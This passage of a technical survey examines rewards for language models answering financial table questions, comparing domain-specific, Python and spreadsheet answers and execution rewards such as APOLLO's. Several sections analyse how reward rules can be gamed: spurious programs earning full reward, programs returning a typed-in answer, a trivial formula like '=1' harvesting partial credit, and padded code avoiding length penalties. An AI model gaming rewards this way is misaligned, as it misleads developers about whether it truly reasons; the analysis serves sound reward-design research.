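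Even if the system tries every program, standard reinforcement learning can still favor a spurious one, because it strengthens each rewarded program in proportion to its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the strengthening, although both earn the same reward.

GRPO can have both problems because it learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose a model writes a spurious program 10% of the time and the correct one 0.1% of the time. A group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including the spurious program and only a 1.6% chance of including the correct one.

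Guu and colleagues saw the effect in a system trained with a related method. On one training example, the system assigned a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program, which identified a person by position in the line. In testing, the system identified people only by position, never by their clothes. The researchers changed the search to try unlikely programs more often and reinforced the rewarded programs more evenly. In the domain with hats and shirts, accuracy on five-instruction sequences rose from 32.5% to 46.2%. In another domain, the new method did no better than standard reinforcement learning.

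Other methods of the time also had trouble choosing among programs that produced the right answer. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) describes one that treated the program the system scored highest among these as the correct one, which helps only if the system already scores the right program above the others.

Spurious programs may be less of a problem with FinQA. The systems of 2016 and 2017 began with little or no knowledge of what words meant, whereas a modern language model has read a great deal of finance before its first reward. It is far more likely to divide by last year's revenue than by an arbitrary number that happens to give the right answer. The share of spurious programs among all possible programs that match the answer is therefore a poor guide to their share among the programs a model actually writes.

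Guu and colleagues also point out that the errors may cancel across examples, because the correct reading of "yellow hat" works every time while spurious readings differ from one example to the next. Ignoring the share price is more worrying because a model can do it consistently and earn the reward whenever the price hasn't moved.

### Rates in recent language models

Researchers have measured how often language models give right answers with flawed reasoning, mostly in mathematics. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports human checks of solutions to olympiad problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses an automatic score to assess three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *AGORA* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions from archives of workplace documents, and its developers inspected every correct run by the two strongest models. The table also includes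 Uesato and colleagues' results on grade-school problems.

| Source | Task | Who or what checked | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | people | 3.4% to 19.8%, depending on training |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | GSM8K | automatic score | 44.3% to 62.7%, depending on the model |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | olympiad mathematics | people | 50.4% (59 of 117) |
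| *AGORA* | workplace documents | people | none found in 413 |

The two GSM8K results are hard to reconcile. Uesato and colleagues used a model about ten times as large, which may explain part of the difference, but the scoring probably explains more. Any solution with an automatic score below 0.8 counts as flawed. The model with the highest rate also wrote the longest reasoning, which gave it more chances to lose points.

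Automatic checks can also miss flawed reasoning. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, combined arithmetic checks with a judge model, and together they caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

The olympiad figure is more trustworthy because people checked the solutions, but they applied a demanding standard. An olympiad solution has to prove its answer, so a model fails if it finds the right number from a pattern but leaves a gap in the proof. A FinQA derivation usually has one or two steps and nothing to prove, so the rate of right numbers from wrong derivations is probably much lower there.

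The AGORA audit is the most encouraging result. Finding no cases in 413 would normally put the true rate below about 0.7%. However, the inspectors were looking for runs that read the answer from a file or skipped the intended reasoning, so they could have missed a genuine calculation that happened to reach the right number with a wrong operand. The models were also among the strongest of mid-2026 and did their calculations in code.

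### Whether the reward reduces flawed reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that a reward for right answers favors sound reasoning even though it never checks the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

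$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average, but it can still reinforce individual unsound attempts. Suppose half the attempts are sound and always right, and 5% of the unsound ones are right by coincidence. Sound attempts then have an advantage of +0.95 and unsound ones average −0.95, but each unsound attempt that is right also gets +0.95. On the share question, the program that leaves out the price gets the right answer every time, so GRPO rewards it as much as the gold program. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way when a model's bias happens to produce the right answer.

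Their experiments support the general argument. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model with a version of it trained on right answers, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The original model eventually caught up when one right answer was enough, but on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems it didn't catch up when the reasoning also had to be sound. A smaller model checked the reasoning in each solution three times, and the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts by hand.

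They also tracked the reasoning during their own training run. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet the judge still found flaws in the reasoning behind a substantial fraction of those answers. GRPO can do little to fix the remaining flaws, because a group provides no training signal when every attempt reaches the right answer.

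### Financial tables

Nobody appears to have published how often right answers about financial tables come from spurious derivations. Studies usually examine wrong answers. *T²-RAGBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions on financial text and tables, includes a manual review of 1,583 errors, and *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 errors on FinQA. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the correct intermediate answers for a set of financial search questions, but it gives full marks for a right final answer and checks the intermediate answers only when the final one is wrong.

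*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a Chinese financial benchmark, has a marking scheme closer to what such a measurement needs. Its judge first checks the final answer, then scores the steps if that answer is right.

FinQA's results allow a rough estimate of how often a right number comes from a wrong program. Chen and colleagues' best model got the right result on 61.24% of the test questions, but its program was mathematically equivalent to the gold program on only 58.86%. The difference is about 27 questions, or 3.9% of the right answers. Some of those programs were spurious, like the one for the $42 shares, and others were valid alternatives. Finance professionals who answered a sample of the questions had almost the same share of mismatches, 4.0%, and most of their programs were presumably valid. The model's true rate of spurious programs could therefore be well below 3.9%, although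 this estimate leaves out mistakes that went undetected because two cells held the same number.

That estimate applies to a 2021 model trained to imitate expert programs. A model trained only on final numbers learns without such examples, so its rate could be higher.

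## Forms an executable answer can take

A developer who wants a model to output its calculation as well as the final number has to choose a language for the calculation. FinQA's annotators used a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language designed for one task. Most later researchers have used Python, and a spreadsheet formula would also work. The choice affects which mistakes a checker can detect.

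### One answer in three languages

Take the earlier question about the percentage change in the total value of non-vested shares, whose price stayed at $42. This is FinQA's gold program:

```
multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)
```

The same calculation in Python could look like this:

```
shares_2009, price_2009 = 762, 42
shares_2010, price_2010 = 713, 42
value_2009 = shares_2009 * price_2009
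value_2010 = shares_2010 * price_2010
answer = (value_2010 - value_2009) / value_2009
```

In a spreadsheet, suppose row 2 holds the 2009 figures and row 3 the 2010 figures, with share counts in column B and prices in column C:

```
=(B3*C3-B2*C2)/(B2*C2)
```

All three return −0.0643. The DSL program doesn't show which year's price each 42 is. The Python version labels the prices, but the labels don't affect the result, so `price_2010 = 42` runs the same way whichever cell the 42 came from. Only the formula identifies the cells. If a model used the 2009 price for both years, the formula would contain C2 where C3 belongs, and a reader could see the mistake even though the result is still right.

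### FinQA's ten operations

Chen and colleagues chose the operations after consulting financial experts. Six do arithmetic or compare two numbers, and four summarize a row of the table.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| `add(a, b)` | a + b |
| `subtract(a, b)` | a − b |
| `multiply(a, b)` | a × b |
| `divide(a, b)` | a ÷ b |
| `exp(a, b)` | a to the power of b |
| `greater(a, b)` | yes if a is larger than b, otherwise no |
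| `table-sum(row)` | sum of the row's numbers |
| `table-average(row)` | average of the row's numbers |
| `table-max(row)` | largest number in the row |
| `table-min(row)` | smallest number in the row |

The table operations take the name of a row. The other operations take numbers from the report, results of earlier steps, or named constants. Steps are numbered from zero, so `#2` is the result of the third step.

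Constants such as `const_1000` mostly convert units. One question asks what percentage a $945.5 million revolving credit facility is of a $1.4 billion senior credit facility. The gold program, `multiply(1.4, const_1000), divide(945.5, #0)`, first converts billions to millions and returns 67.5%. Constants also supply numbers that the question only implies, such as the 3 needed to average three years. The best FinQA model of 2021 correctly answered only 43.88% of the questions with constants, compared with 61.24% of all questions. On the credit question, it incorrectly generated `divide(945.5, const_1000)`.

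The language lacks many operations. Its table operations cover one whole row, so `table-average` on the 2010 row of the share table would average 713 shares with a price of $42 and return 377.5. No operation works down a column. `table-max` can find the highest revenue but not the year it occurred, and no operation can use the yes or no from `greater` to choose between two calculations. Without logarithms or loops, a program can't calculate how long an investment takes to double, or search for the interest rate at which a series of payments breaks even. The annotators' limit of five steps also ruled out some simple calculations, such as averaging six figures from the text, which takes five additions and a division.

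These restrictions make programs easier to check. With so few operations, software can turn two programs into algebraic expressions and test whether they are equal, which is how FinQA computes program accuracy. FinQA also limits its own model to operands from the numbers and row names in its input, the constants and earlier results, and it blocks programs with invalid structure. A language model that writes the DSL as ordinary text can use any number unless the developer checks the operands.

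### What Python adds

Two papers released weeks apart in late 2022 proposed prompting language models to answer in Python. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced program of thought. Neither method involves training. The prompt contains a few solved examples, each with a question and a program, and the model writes a program in the same style for a new question. A Python interpreter then runs the program to get the answer.

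Python can express much longer calculations than FinQA's DSL. Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues (2023), in *BizBench*, a set of eight financial tasks, give the example of a project that costs $500 today and pays $500 in year five and another $500 in year ten. The question asks for its net present value at a discount rate of 10%, to the nearest dollar. Their program defines the present value of a payment once, uses the definition twice, subtracts the cost and rounds the result to $3. In FinQA's DSL, this would take at least six steps:

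```
exp(1.1, 5), divide(500, #0), exp(1.1, 10), divide(500, #2), add(#1, #3), subtract(#4, 500)
```

That is one step over the annotators' limit, and the result is 3.23 because the DSL can't round.

The same freedom lets a model avoid showing a calculation. `answer = -0.0643` is a valid Python program, but running it doesn't reveal how the model got the number. A model can also put its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter skips. Chen, Ma and colleagues saw this happen when they gave a model instructions but no examples, so they made the model slightly less likely to generate the symbol that starts a comment. They also blocked its programs from importing extra modules, because the code could delete files.

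No checker can decide in every case whether two Python programs are equivalent. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A developer would write a second program that runs the original and then returns 5, and use the checker to compare it with a program that simply returns 5. The two are equivalent only if the original stops. This is less of a problem for financial questions. The Python answer to the share question contains only assignments and arithmetic, so software could reduce it to the same algebra as the gold program. A developer could accept only programs of that kind, but would then lose most of what Python adds.

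### Naming cells instead of copying numbers

Spreadsheet formulas also allow more than FinQA's DSL, including conditions, lookups and sums over columns. Their main advantage for checking is that they can refer to a cell. If someone changes the 2010 share price from $42 to $45, the formula's result updates to +0.25%, but a program that copied the number still contains 42.

More than a third of FinQA's questions need a number from the text, which a cell reference can't point to unless someone first puts that number in a cell. A formula can also contain typed-in numbers, including the final answer. A reader without the table can't tell what `C3` refers to, while a variable name like `price_2010` at least indicates what the number is supposed to be.

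Python programs can also refer to cells by their labels. For a set of TAT-QA questions that the table alone can answer, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues loaded the table into a data structure that a program can search by row and column label. To find the change in a company's foreign revenue, the program looks up the "Foreign" row under 2019 and 2018 and subtracts 19.9 from 11.8. Unlike variable names, these labels affect the result, because a wrong label retrieves a different number or causes an error.

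### Converting FinQA to Python

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also made CodeFinQA, which gives Python solutions for 5,513 of FinQA's 8,281 questions. In their example, revenue rises from $27.8 billion to $28.9 billion, and the task is to find the percentage change. The FinQA derivation subtracts and divides, and returns 0.0396. Their Python version is easier to read. It does the same calculation with named variables, then multiplies by 100 and returns 3.96. Because the stored answer is a hundred times larger, a reward rule that works for one dataset could reject correct answers in the other.

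Financial experts wrote FinQA's programs, but language models generated part of the code when FinQA was converted to CodeFinQA. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues assumed that code was correct if its result matched the gold answer or came close, and they acknowledge that this could let in wrong solutions. For the share question, code that leaves out the price would have passed. A developer who used CodeFinQA's Python solutions as references might therefore reward models for reproducing spurious derivations.

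*DOCMATH-EVAL* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of questions on financial documents. One of its four parts contains 1,000 questions based on FinQA and TAT-QA. Annotators removed questions with incorrect annotations, added the expected scale to the wording (such as "in billions"), and rewrote each solution as Python with named variables. Their software ran every solution, but only to check that it finished without errors and returned a number. Manual rewriting is slower than automatic conversion, but it meant that someone read each derivation.

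### Exact arithmetic and a visible derivation

When an answer is a program, the interpreter does the arithmetic exactly, and the program shows how the number was calculated. Accuracy scores measure the benefit of exact arithmetic but not the benefit of seeing the calculation, which helps only if a person or a checking rule examines the program.

The early gains in accuracy were large. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, in three ways, and the table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly each way.

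| Test | Number only | Written reasoning | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| ConvFinQA | 40.0 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| TAT-QA | 55.0 | 61.4 | 69.0 |

On FinQA, GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 58.2% with written reasoning and 74.0% with Python. The researchers attribute most of the gains on FinQA and ConvFinQA to more accurate arithmetic, because Codex often miscalculated with large numbers. They accepted written answers within 0.1% of the correct answer on FinQA, so strict marking doesn't explain the result there.

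Another of their tests supports this explanation. On FinQA, Codex scored 61.6% when the example programs used names like `a` and `b`, and 58.9% when it had to write a single equation with no intermediate steps. Even the single equation scored 18.5 points higher than written reasoning, so about three-quarters of the 24.1-point gain remained without the steps. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the single equation scored 45.8%, against 63.1% for written reasoning. Breaking a problem into steps matters more on GSM8K, whereas FinQA's calculations are short but involve awkward numbers.

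Gao and colleagues tested how much the interpreter contributes. On GSM8K, Codex scored 72.0% when Python ran its programs, 23.2% when it had to write a program and then predict the result itself, and 65.6% with written reasoning. The gap between the first two scores probably exaggerates the interpreter's value. Written reasoning works out each number along the way, but the program left intermediate results as variable names, so the model had to produce the final number in one step.

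A fairer test replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when the model reasoned in text, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote Python. In 16 of 25 cases the researchers examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same as for the original problem, so the larger numbers had mostly caused arithmetic errors.

Readable names can also help the model. In a related GSM8K test, accuracy was 71.8% with meaningful variable names and 59.0% without them. Adding comments to the programs with meaningless names raised accuracy to 69.0%. Meaningful names and comments don't change what a program computes, so any help from them comes before the program runs.

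### Reasoning models with and without code

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so they have less to gain from an interpreter. Tang and colleagues compared written reasoning with Python on questions of different difficulty. Their easy questions take an average of 1.77 operations to solve, similar to FinQA's, while their hard ones take 10.12.

| Model | Easy, written | Easy, Python | Hard, written | Hard, Python |
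|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 88.1 | 65.6 | 83.6 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 88.8 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 88.0 | not tested | 81.1 | 89.1 |

GPT-4o is the only one of these models that wasn't trained for long reasoning, and Python helped it most. On easy questions, Python made almost no difference to any model. On the hard questions, DeepSeek-R1 gained about five correct answers out of 238. Only six of CodeFinQA's 795 test questions count as hard by the same measure, so exact arithmetic probably adds little to these models' accuracy on FinQA.

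Python can still save money by using fewer tokens. On the hard questions, GPT-4o used 54,000 tokens with Python and 173,000 with written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 needed 742,000 tokens of written reasoning to match the accuracy GPT-4o reached with Python. Tang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 plan the solution and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn the plan into code, which raised accuracy on the hard questions to 87.8%. By their count, this corrected 91.7% of DeepSeek-R1's calculation errors.

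He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger differences in *FinMathBench*. They filled 148 financial formulas with random values and had a language model write questions around them in Chinese. They then linked some of the questions so that one answer fed into the next, which gave 946 questions needing one to four formulas. Of the 40 models they tested, 35 did better with Python, four did better with written reasoning, and one got nothing right either way. Three of the four scored below 6% with both methods.

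Python helped Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model overall, more on longer calculations. It raised the model's score from 88.4% to 89.6% on one-formula questions, and from 42.1% to 54.4% on four-formula questions. DeepSeek-R1 improved much more, from 63.6% to 77.7% across all questions. Some of that gain may come from the test's limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, since He and colleagues report that reasoning models sometimes reached it mid-calculation. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, which probably need an interpreter even less for short calculations.

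An interpreter can't correct a program that uses the wrong formula or the wrong figures. A study by He and colleagues looked at 58 three-formula questions that GPT-4o got wrong with Python, although it had solved each of the three parts separately. They found 64 errors: 34 wrong formulas, 18 wrong values taken from the question, 9 mistakes with units and 3 cases of faulty Python. Chen, Ma and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they reviewed 198 Codex answers marked wrong on TAT-QA. Codex had used wrong values in 47% of them, wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct.

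Models sometimes change a correct figure because it looks unusual. One FinMathBench question gives a fund's subscription fee as 0.1089, or 10.89%, which is possible but far above the normal range. Of the 34 models that mentioned the fee, 11 treated it as 0.1089%. Exact calculation doesn't fix that mistake, but a program would contain 0.001089, which anyone could compare with the question.

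## Rewarding the result of running the program

An execution reward runs the program that a model wrote and compares the result with the gold answer. If $p$ is the program, $T$ the table and $a^*$ the gold answer, the simplest version is

$$R(p, a^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{match}\big(\mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{run}(p, T)),\ \mathrm{norm}(a^*)\big) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

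This reward is the same as the final-number reward, except that the rule gets its number by running a program instead of extracting it from the model's text.

### Why a spurious program still earns the reward

The argument that this is still an outcome reward is short.

1. The reward depends on the program only through its result.
2. The rule compares that result with the gold answer in the same way as a final-number reward.
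3. A spurious program returns the gold answer on the table in question.
4. Therefore a spurious program earns the full reward.

On the question about the $42 shares, `subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)` returns −6.43% and receives a reward of 1, as the same reasoning in prose would. The program would give the wrong answer if the price had changed, but the rule never runs it with another price.

Some reward rules also check the program's text. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) trains a model to write Python for table questions with a weighted reward: 0.1 for format, 0.2 for running, 0.2 for using the same table operations as a reference program, and 0.5 for output that resembles the reference program's output. A spurious program with none of the reference's operations could still earn 0.8. The reference programs come from a model's earlier attempts, kept because they led to the right final answer,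 so some may be spurious too.

Comparing the program's result with the gold answer still raises most of the old problems, such as whether to accept 14 when the gold answer is 0.14. *ReasonTabQA* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the two match, which also brings back the judge's mistakes.

The claim about spurious programs is true by definition, and Guu and colleagues showed how such programs can displace correct ones under this same reward. The same weakness exists in software engineering, where developers reward a model if its code passes a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that incorrect code sometimes passes, and that training then reinforces it. An execution reward for a table question amounts to a single test, while a software test suite usually runs the code on many inputs.

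### What running the program changes

Running the program does change which attempts earn the reward. The table compares prose and programs on the share question.

| Model's attempt | Prose with a final number | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Right method, but an arithmetic slip gives −6.34% | reject | accept, since the interpreter does the arithmetic |
| Right method, with a mistake in notation | accept | reject if the program won't run |
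| Steps that lead to another number, then "−6.43%" | accept | reject |
| Change in the number of shares | accept | accept |
| "−6.43%" and no calculation | accept | accept, as `answer = -0.0643` |

The main benefit is fewer false rejects, because a model with the right method no longer loses the reward to bad arithmetic. But exact arithmetic helps spurious derivations just as much. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts use a sound method, a wrong method has a chance $s$ of matching the gold answer by coincidence, and the model does its written arithmetic correctly with probability $c$. If slips are equally common in both kinds of attempt and never produce the gold answer, the share of rewarded attempts with a wrong method is

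$$\frac{(1-q)\,s\,c}{q\,c + (1-q)\,s\,c} = \frac{(1-q)\,s}{q + (1-q)\,s}$$

The $c$ cancels, so with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$, 4.8% of the rewarded attempts are spurious whether the model's arithmetic is always right or right only 80% of the time. An interpreter increases the number of rewarded attempts but doesn't reduce the share that are spurious.

Programs also introduce mistakes that prose avoids. *Fortune* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write spreadsheet formulas, and its examples include errors in both text reasoning and formulas. When asked how many elections a party won with at least 75 seats, a model reasoning in text counted 22, while `=COUNTIF(D2:D28, ">=75")` correctly returned 13. When asked how many albums a rapper had released, a model reasoning in text correctly answered 4, but the formula returned 5 because it counted "nan", the table's marker for a missing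 value, as an album.

A developer can also check the derivation further by comparing its operands with the table or running it on different data. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used the second check on true-or-false statements about images. Each statement came with four images, and a program earned the reward only if it was right about all of them, which cut the chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. The execution reward doesn't include these checks, which need extra data or rules.

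### Programs that return a typed-in answer

Most current systems let the model reason in prose before it writes the program, so the model can work out the number in the prose and write a program that only returns it. In that case, the execution reward is equivalent to a final-number reward. The number still follows from the program, but only trivially, because the program contains none of the operations used to calculate it.

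The limits on operands made it hard for FinQA's original model to write an answer directly into a program, but a language model that writes the DSL as ordinary text could write `multiply(-0.0643, const_1)`, which returns -0.0643.

Whether training encourages this depends on how good the model's own arithmetic is. Suppose half the attempts at a question are real programs, which are right 80% of the time, and half are typed-in answers, which are right 60% of the time. In a large GRPO group, the real programs have an average advantage of +0.22 and the typed-in answers −0.22, so training favors real programs. If both are right equally often, both averages are zero and training favors neither. Strong reasoning models are already close to that point on short questions, where Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between written reasoning and Python.

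Jin, Xin and colleagues (2025) added penalties to discourage programs that print a typed-in answer instead of calculating it. Their system, *Table-r1*, writes Python to answer table questions and is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' Table-R1, which answers in text. They describe a heavy penalty for incorrect programs that run, with `print(final answer)` as the example, and a penalty of up to 0.5 points for very short code. As described, the heavy penalty applies only to wrong answers. A correct typed-in answer could therefore earn 1.5 points for the answer, 0.75 for valid code and 0.75 for format, which leaves 2.5 after the full length penalty. That is more than a real program earns if its result is completely wrong. A model can also avoid the length penalty by padding its code, and the penalty may affect legitimate programs such as `print(914 / 391)`, which is short because the question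 is easy.

Their setup has a better safeguard, though they adopted it to save space. The model sees only the first ten rows of a table, but its code runs on the whole table. If the answer depends on a later row, the model can't work it out in prose.

Typed-in answers seem to have been uncommon in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Their model's formulas on FinQA contained an average of 1.98 operators and 2.94 variables, whereas a typed-in answer would have none. They also trained a version that wrote its formula with no prose first, so it had nowhere else to do the calculation. That version scored 61.99% on FinQA, compared with 62.16% for the version that reasoned first, a difference of about two questions.

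Typing in part of the answer is harder to rule out. One question from Cao and colleagues is how many times drivers from the United States won a race in a table of results. The model's formula names four drivers, starting with Rick Mears, counts how often each appears in the winners' column and adds up the counts. It returns the gold answer, 15, and they present it as a success. The spreadsheet did the counting, but the model had already selected the American drivers before it wrote the formula. The formula doesn't show how the model selected them, and it would miss any other American winner.

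### APOLLO

*APOLLO* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied an execution reward to FinQA before the current reasoning models. It follows Chen and colleagues' two-part design, in which a retriever picks the sentences and table rows most likely to matter and a generator uses them to write a program in FinQA's DSL.

A question about a company's debt in 2017 illustrates one objection to imitation. It asks what percentage of the total was long-term. Total debt was $4.7 billion and long-term debt was $3,794 million, so the answer is 0.81, or 81%.

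| Program | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Gold: `multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0)` | 3,794 ÷ (4.7 × 1,000) |
| Equivalent: `divide(3794, 4.7), divide(#0, const_1000)` | (3,794 ÷ 4.7) ÷ 1,000 |

Imitation training compares the model's output with the gold program one token at a time. If the model writes an equivalent program that starts with `divide` where the gold program has `multiply`, training pushes it away from a correct method.

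Sun and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The simpler was to add equivalent programs to the training data. They swapped the operands of additions and multiplications, which gives $2^n - 1$ new programs when the gold program has $n$ such steps. They also added steps with no effect: adding a constant and subtracting it again, multiplying by a constant and dividing by it, or multiplying by one. For the debt question, one of these programs is

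```
multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0), add(#1, const_6), subtract(#2, const_6)
```

The program still returns 0.81, and it would give the right answer for any figures, so it isn't spurious. But no analyst would write its last two steps, and an execution reward doesn't penalize a model for including them.

Their other method was reinforcement learning. The generator samples a program, and the rule runs it and assigns a reward.

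| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program won't run | −2 |
| It runs but gives the wrong result | −1 |
| It runs and gives the right result | +1 |

Training minimizes the loss $L = -\mathbb{E}[R]$, the negative of the average reward. Averaging over all possible programs is impractical, so Sun and colleagues estimate the gradient from one sampled program with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$:

$$\nabla_\Theta L \approx -R \, \nabla_\Theta \sum_t \log p(w_t; \Theta)$$

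Here $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights. Moving against this gradient makes every token of a right program more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. The push against a wrong program is twice as strong if it doesn't run. Unlike GRPO, the method doesn't compare the program with other attempts at the same question, so the size and sign of the reward directly affect the update.

The rule uses the gold program's result as the target, so on the Citigroup question a model would lose a point for giving the correct growth rate and gain one for repeating the annotator's mistake.

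The ablation on FinQA's test set shows how much each method added.

| Training of the generator | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of gold programs | 66.95 | 64.62 |
| + swapped operands | 67.07 | 64.62 |
| + add and subtract a constant | 67.25 | 64.95 |
| + multiply and divide by a constant | 67.46 | 65.07 |
| + multiply by one | 66.95 | 64.62 |
| + execution reward | 67.36 | 65.14 |
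| + all equivalent programs, then execution reward | 67.99 | 65.60 |

The reward alone added 0.41 points of execution accuracy, or about five more correct answers on the 1,147 test questions. Training on programs with a pointless multiplication and division added slightly more than the reward did. The full method answered about twelve more questions correctly. These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse some of them. Chen and colleagues' model had scored 61.24%, so APOLLO already had most of its lead over that model before the reward was added, and a better retriever probably supplied part of that lead.

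The program accuracy figures are weak evidence that the reward did not teach the generator many spurious programs. If it had, execution accuracy should have risen faster than program accuracy, but the gap between them was 2.33 points before the reward and 2.22 after it. However, the generator had already learned to imitate gold programs, and the reward changed it very little. A model that starts without such examples would be a harder test.

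A combination of several APOLLO models reached 71.07% on the same test and led FinQA's public leaderboard in November 2022. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* still listed APOLLO as the state of the art in October 2025, although several language models had scored higher by then.

### Credit for programs that run

APOLLO's rule penalizes a wrong result less than a program that won't run, and most later rules make a similar distinction. Cao and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0.2 for a formula that runs but returns a wrong answer, and nothing for one that won't run. Correct formatting adds 0.1 if the formula runs, and incorrect formatting subtracts 2 points.

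One experiment tested how much the credit for running the program matters by changing only that part of the reward. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, and it was trained on HiTab, a set of questions about tables with nested headings.

| Credit for a formula that runs but is wrong | Accuracy on HiTab |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.98 |
| 0.1 | 70.64 |
| 0.2 | 72.32 |
| 0.3 | 72.04 |
| 0.4 | 70.53 |

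Giving a small credit to formulas that ran but produced wrong answers raised the score by more than 12 points. The model was initially poor at writing formulas, so most of its attempts failed. If failed formulas and wrong answers both earn zero, the model isn't rewarded for progressing from one to the other. A final-number reward has no equivalent to this credit because there is no program to run. But the credit teaches a model to write valid formulas, not to choose the right figures, so a model that already writes valid code would gain less from it.

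The credit also rewards formulas that make no attempt at the question. For example, `=1` always runs, so it reliably earns 0.3 points in total. Suppose a real attempt is right with probability $p_r$ and fails to run with probability $p_f$. Real attempts earn more on average than `=1` when $p_r > 0.375\,p_f$ under Cao and colleagues' rule, and when $p_r > 0.5\,p_f$ under APOLLO's. If half of a model's formulas fail to run, it needs to be right more than about 19% of the time under Cao and colleagues' rule and 25% under APOLLO's. Below that, it would earn more on average by always writing `=1`. Cao and colleagues' models evidently didn't end up doing this, and starting with some imitation makes the problem less likely.

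### Spreadsheet formulas against written answers

Cao and colleagues' experiments also include the most direct comparison with a final-number reward on FinQA. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on 45,198 questions from five table datasets, including FinQA's training set. One version of each model wrote a formula, and the other answered in text and was rewarded based on whether its answer was correct. They trained both versions with PPO. In some runs, the model first learned to imitate GPT-4o solutions that gave the right answer. The table shows accuracy on FinQA.

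| Training | Llama, text | Llama, formula | Qwen, text | Qwen, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.37 | 22.67 | 55.54 | 34.44 |
| Imitation only | 50.04 | 58.50 | 59.46 | 58.33 |
| Reward only | 62.60 | 60.85 | 64.34 | 62.16 |
| Imitation, then reward | 56.84 | 71.99 | 64.77 | 69.21 |

With the reward alone, text scored about two points higher than formulas for both models. When imitation came first, formulas scored higher by 4.4 points for Qwen and 15.2 for Llama. The Llama gap is partly due to a poor text run, in which imitation followed by the reward scored almost six points lower than the reward alone. Between each model's best text run and best formula run, formulas lead by 4.4 points for Qwen and 9.4 for Llama.

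Executed formulas probably do better than text on FinQA once a model knows how to write them. The experiment can't show that the reward is the reason, because the formula models also had a spreadsheet to do their arithmetic during the test. They also received credit when their formulas ran, which the text models couldn't. Cao and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens during reinforcement learning, which is a tighter limit for arithmetic written out in text than for a formula. They ran each experiment once and acknowledge that they can't estimate how much the results vary.

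The advantage of formulas also depends on the type of question. On AIT-QA, a set of airline questions that mostly require looking up a figure, Qwen scored 85.43% with text and 79.14% with formulas after the same training. Across all seven test sets, the formula version scored two points higher.

The programming language mattered little, provided it could handle the arithmetic. In a separate experiment with Qwen and no imitation stage, Python scored 65.85% on FinQA and formulas scored 65.89%, while SQL scored 38.79%.

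Cao and colleagues report two different scores for their highest FinQA result, which comes from Formula-R1-Plus, a vote among five text answers and five formulas. The score is 84.22% in their results table but 80.47% in their text. A vote among ten formulas scores 70.10%.

The effect of the reward is easier to isolate when the output stays the same and only the scoring changes. *MERIT* does this for questions about pictures of tables, though without running programs. Rewarding only the answer gave an average accuracy of 85.01% over five tests. Adding a reward for the calculation raised it to 85.39%, and using all the rewards raised it to 85.45%. If those results carry over, most of the formulas' lead on FinQA comes from the spreadsheet's arithmetic and from learning to write formulas that run.

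### Python with a text option

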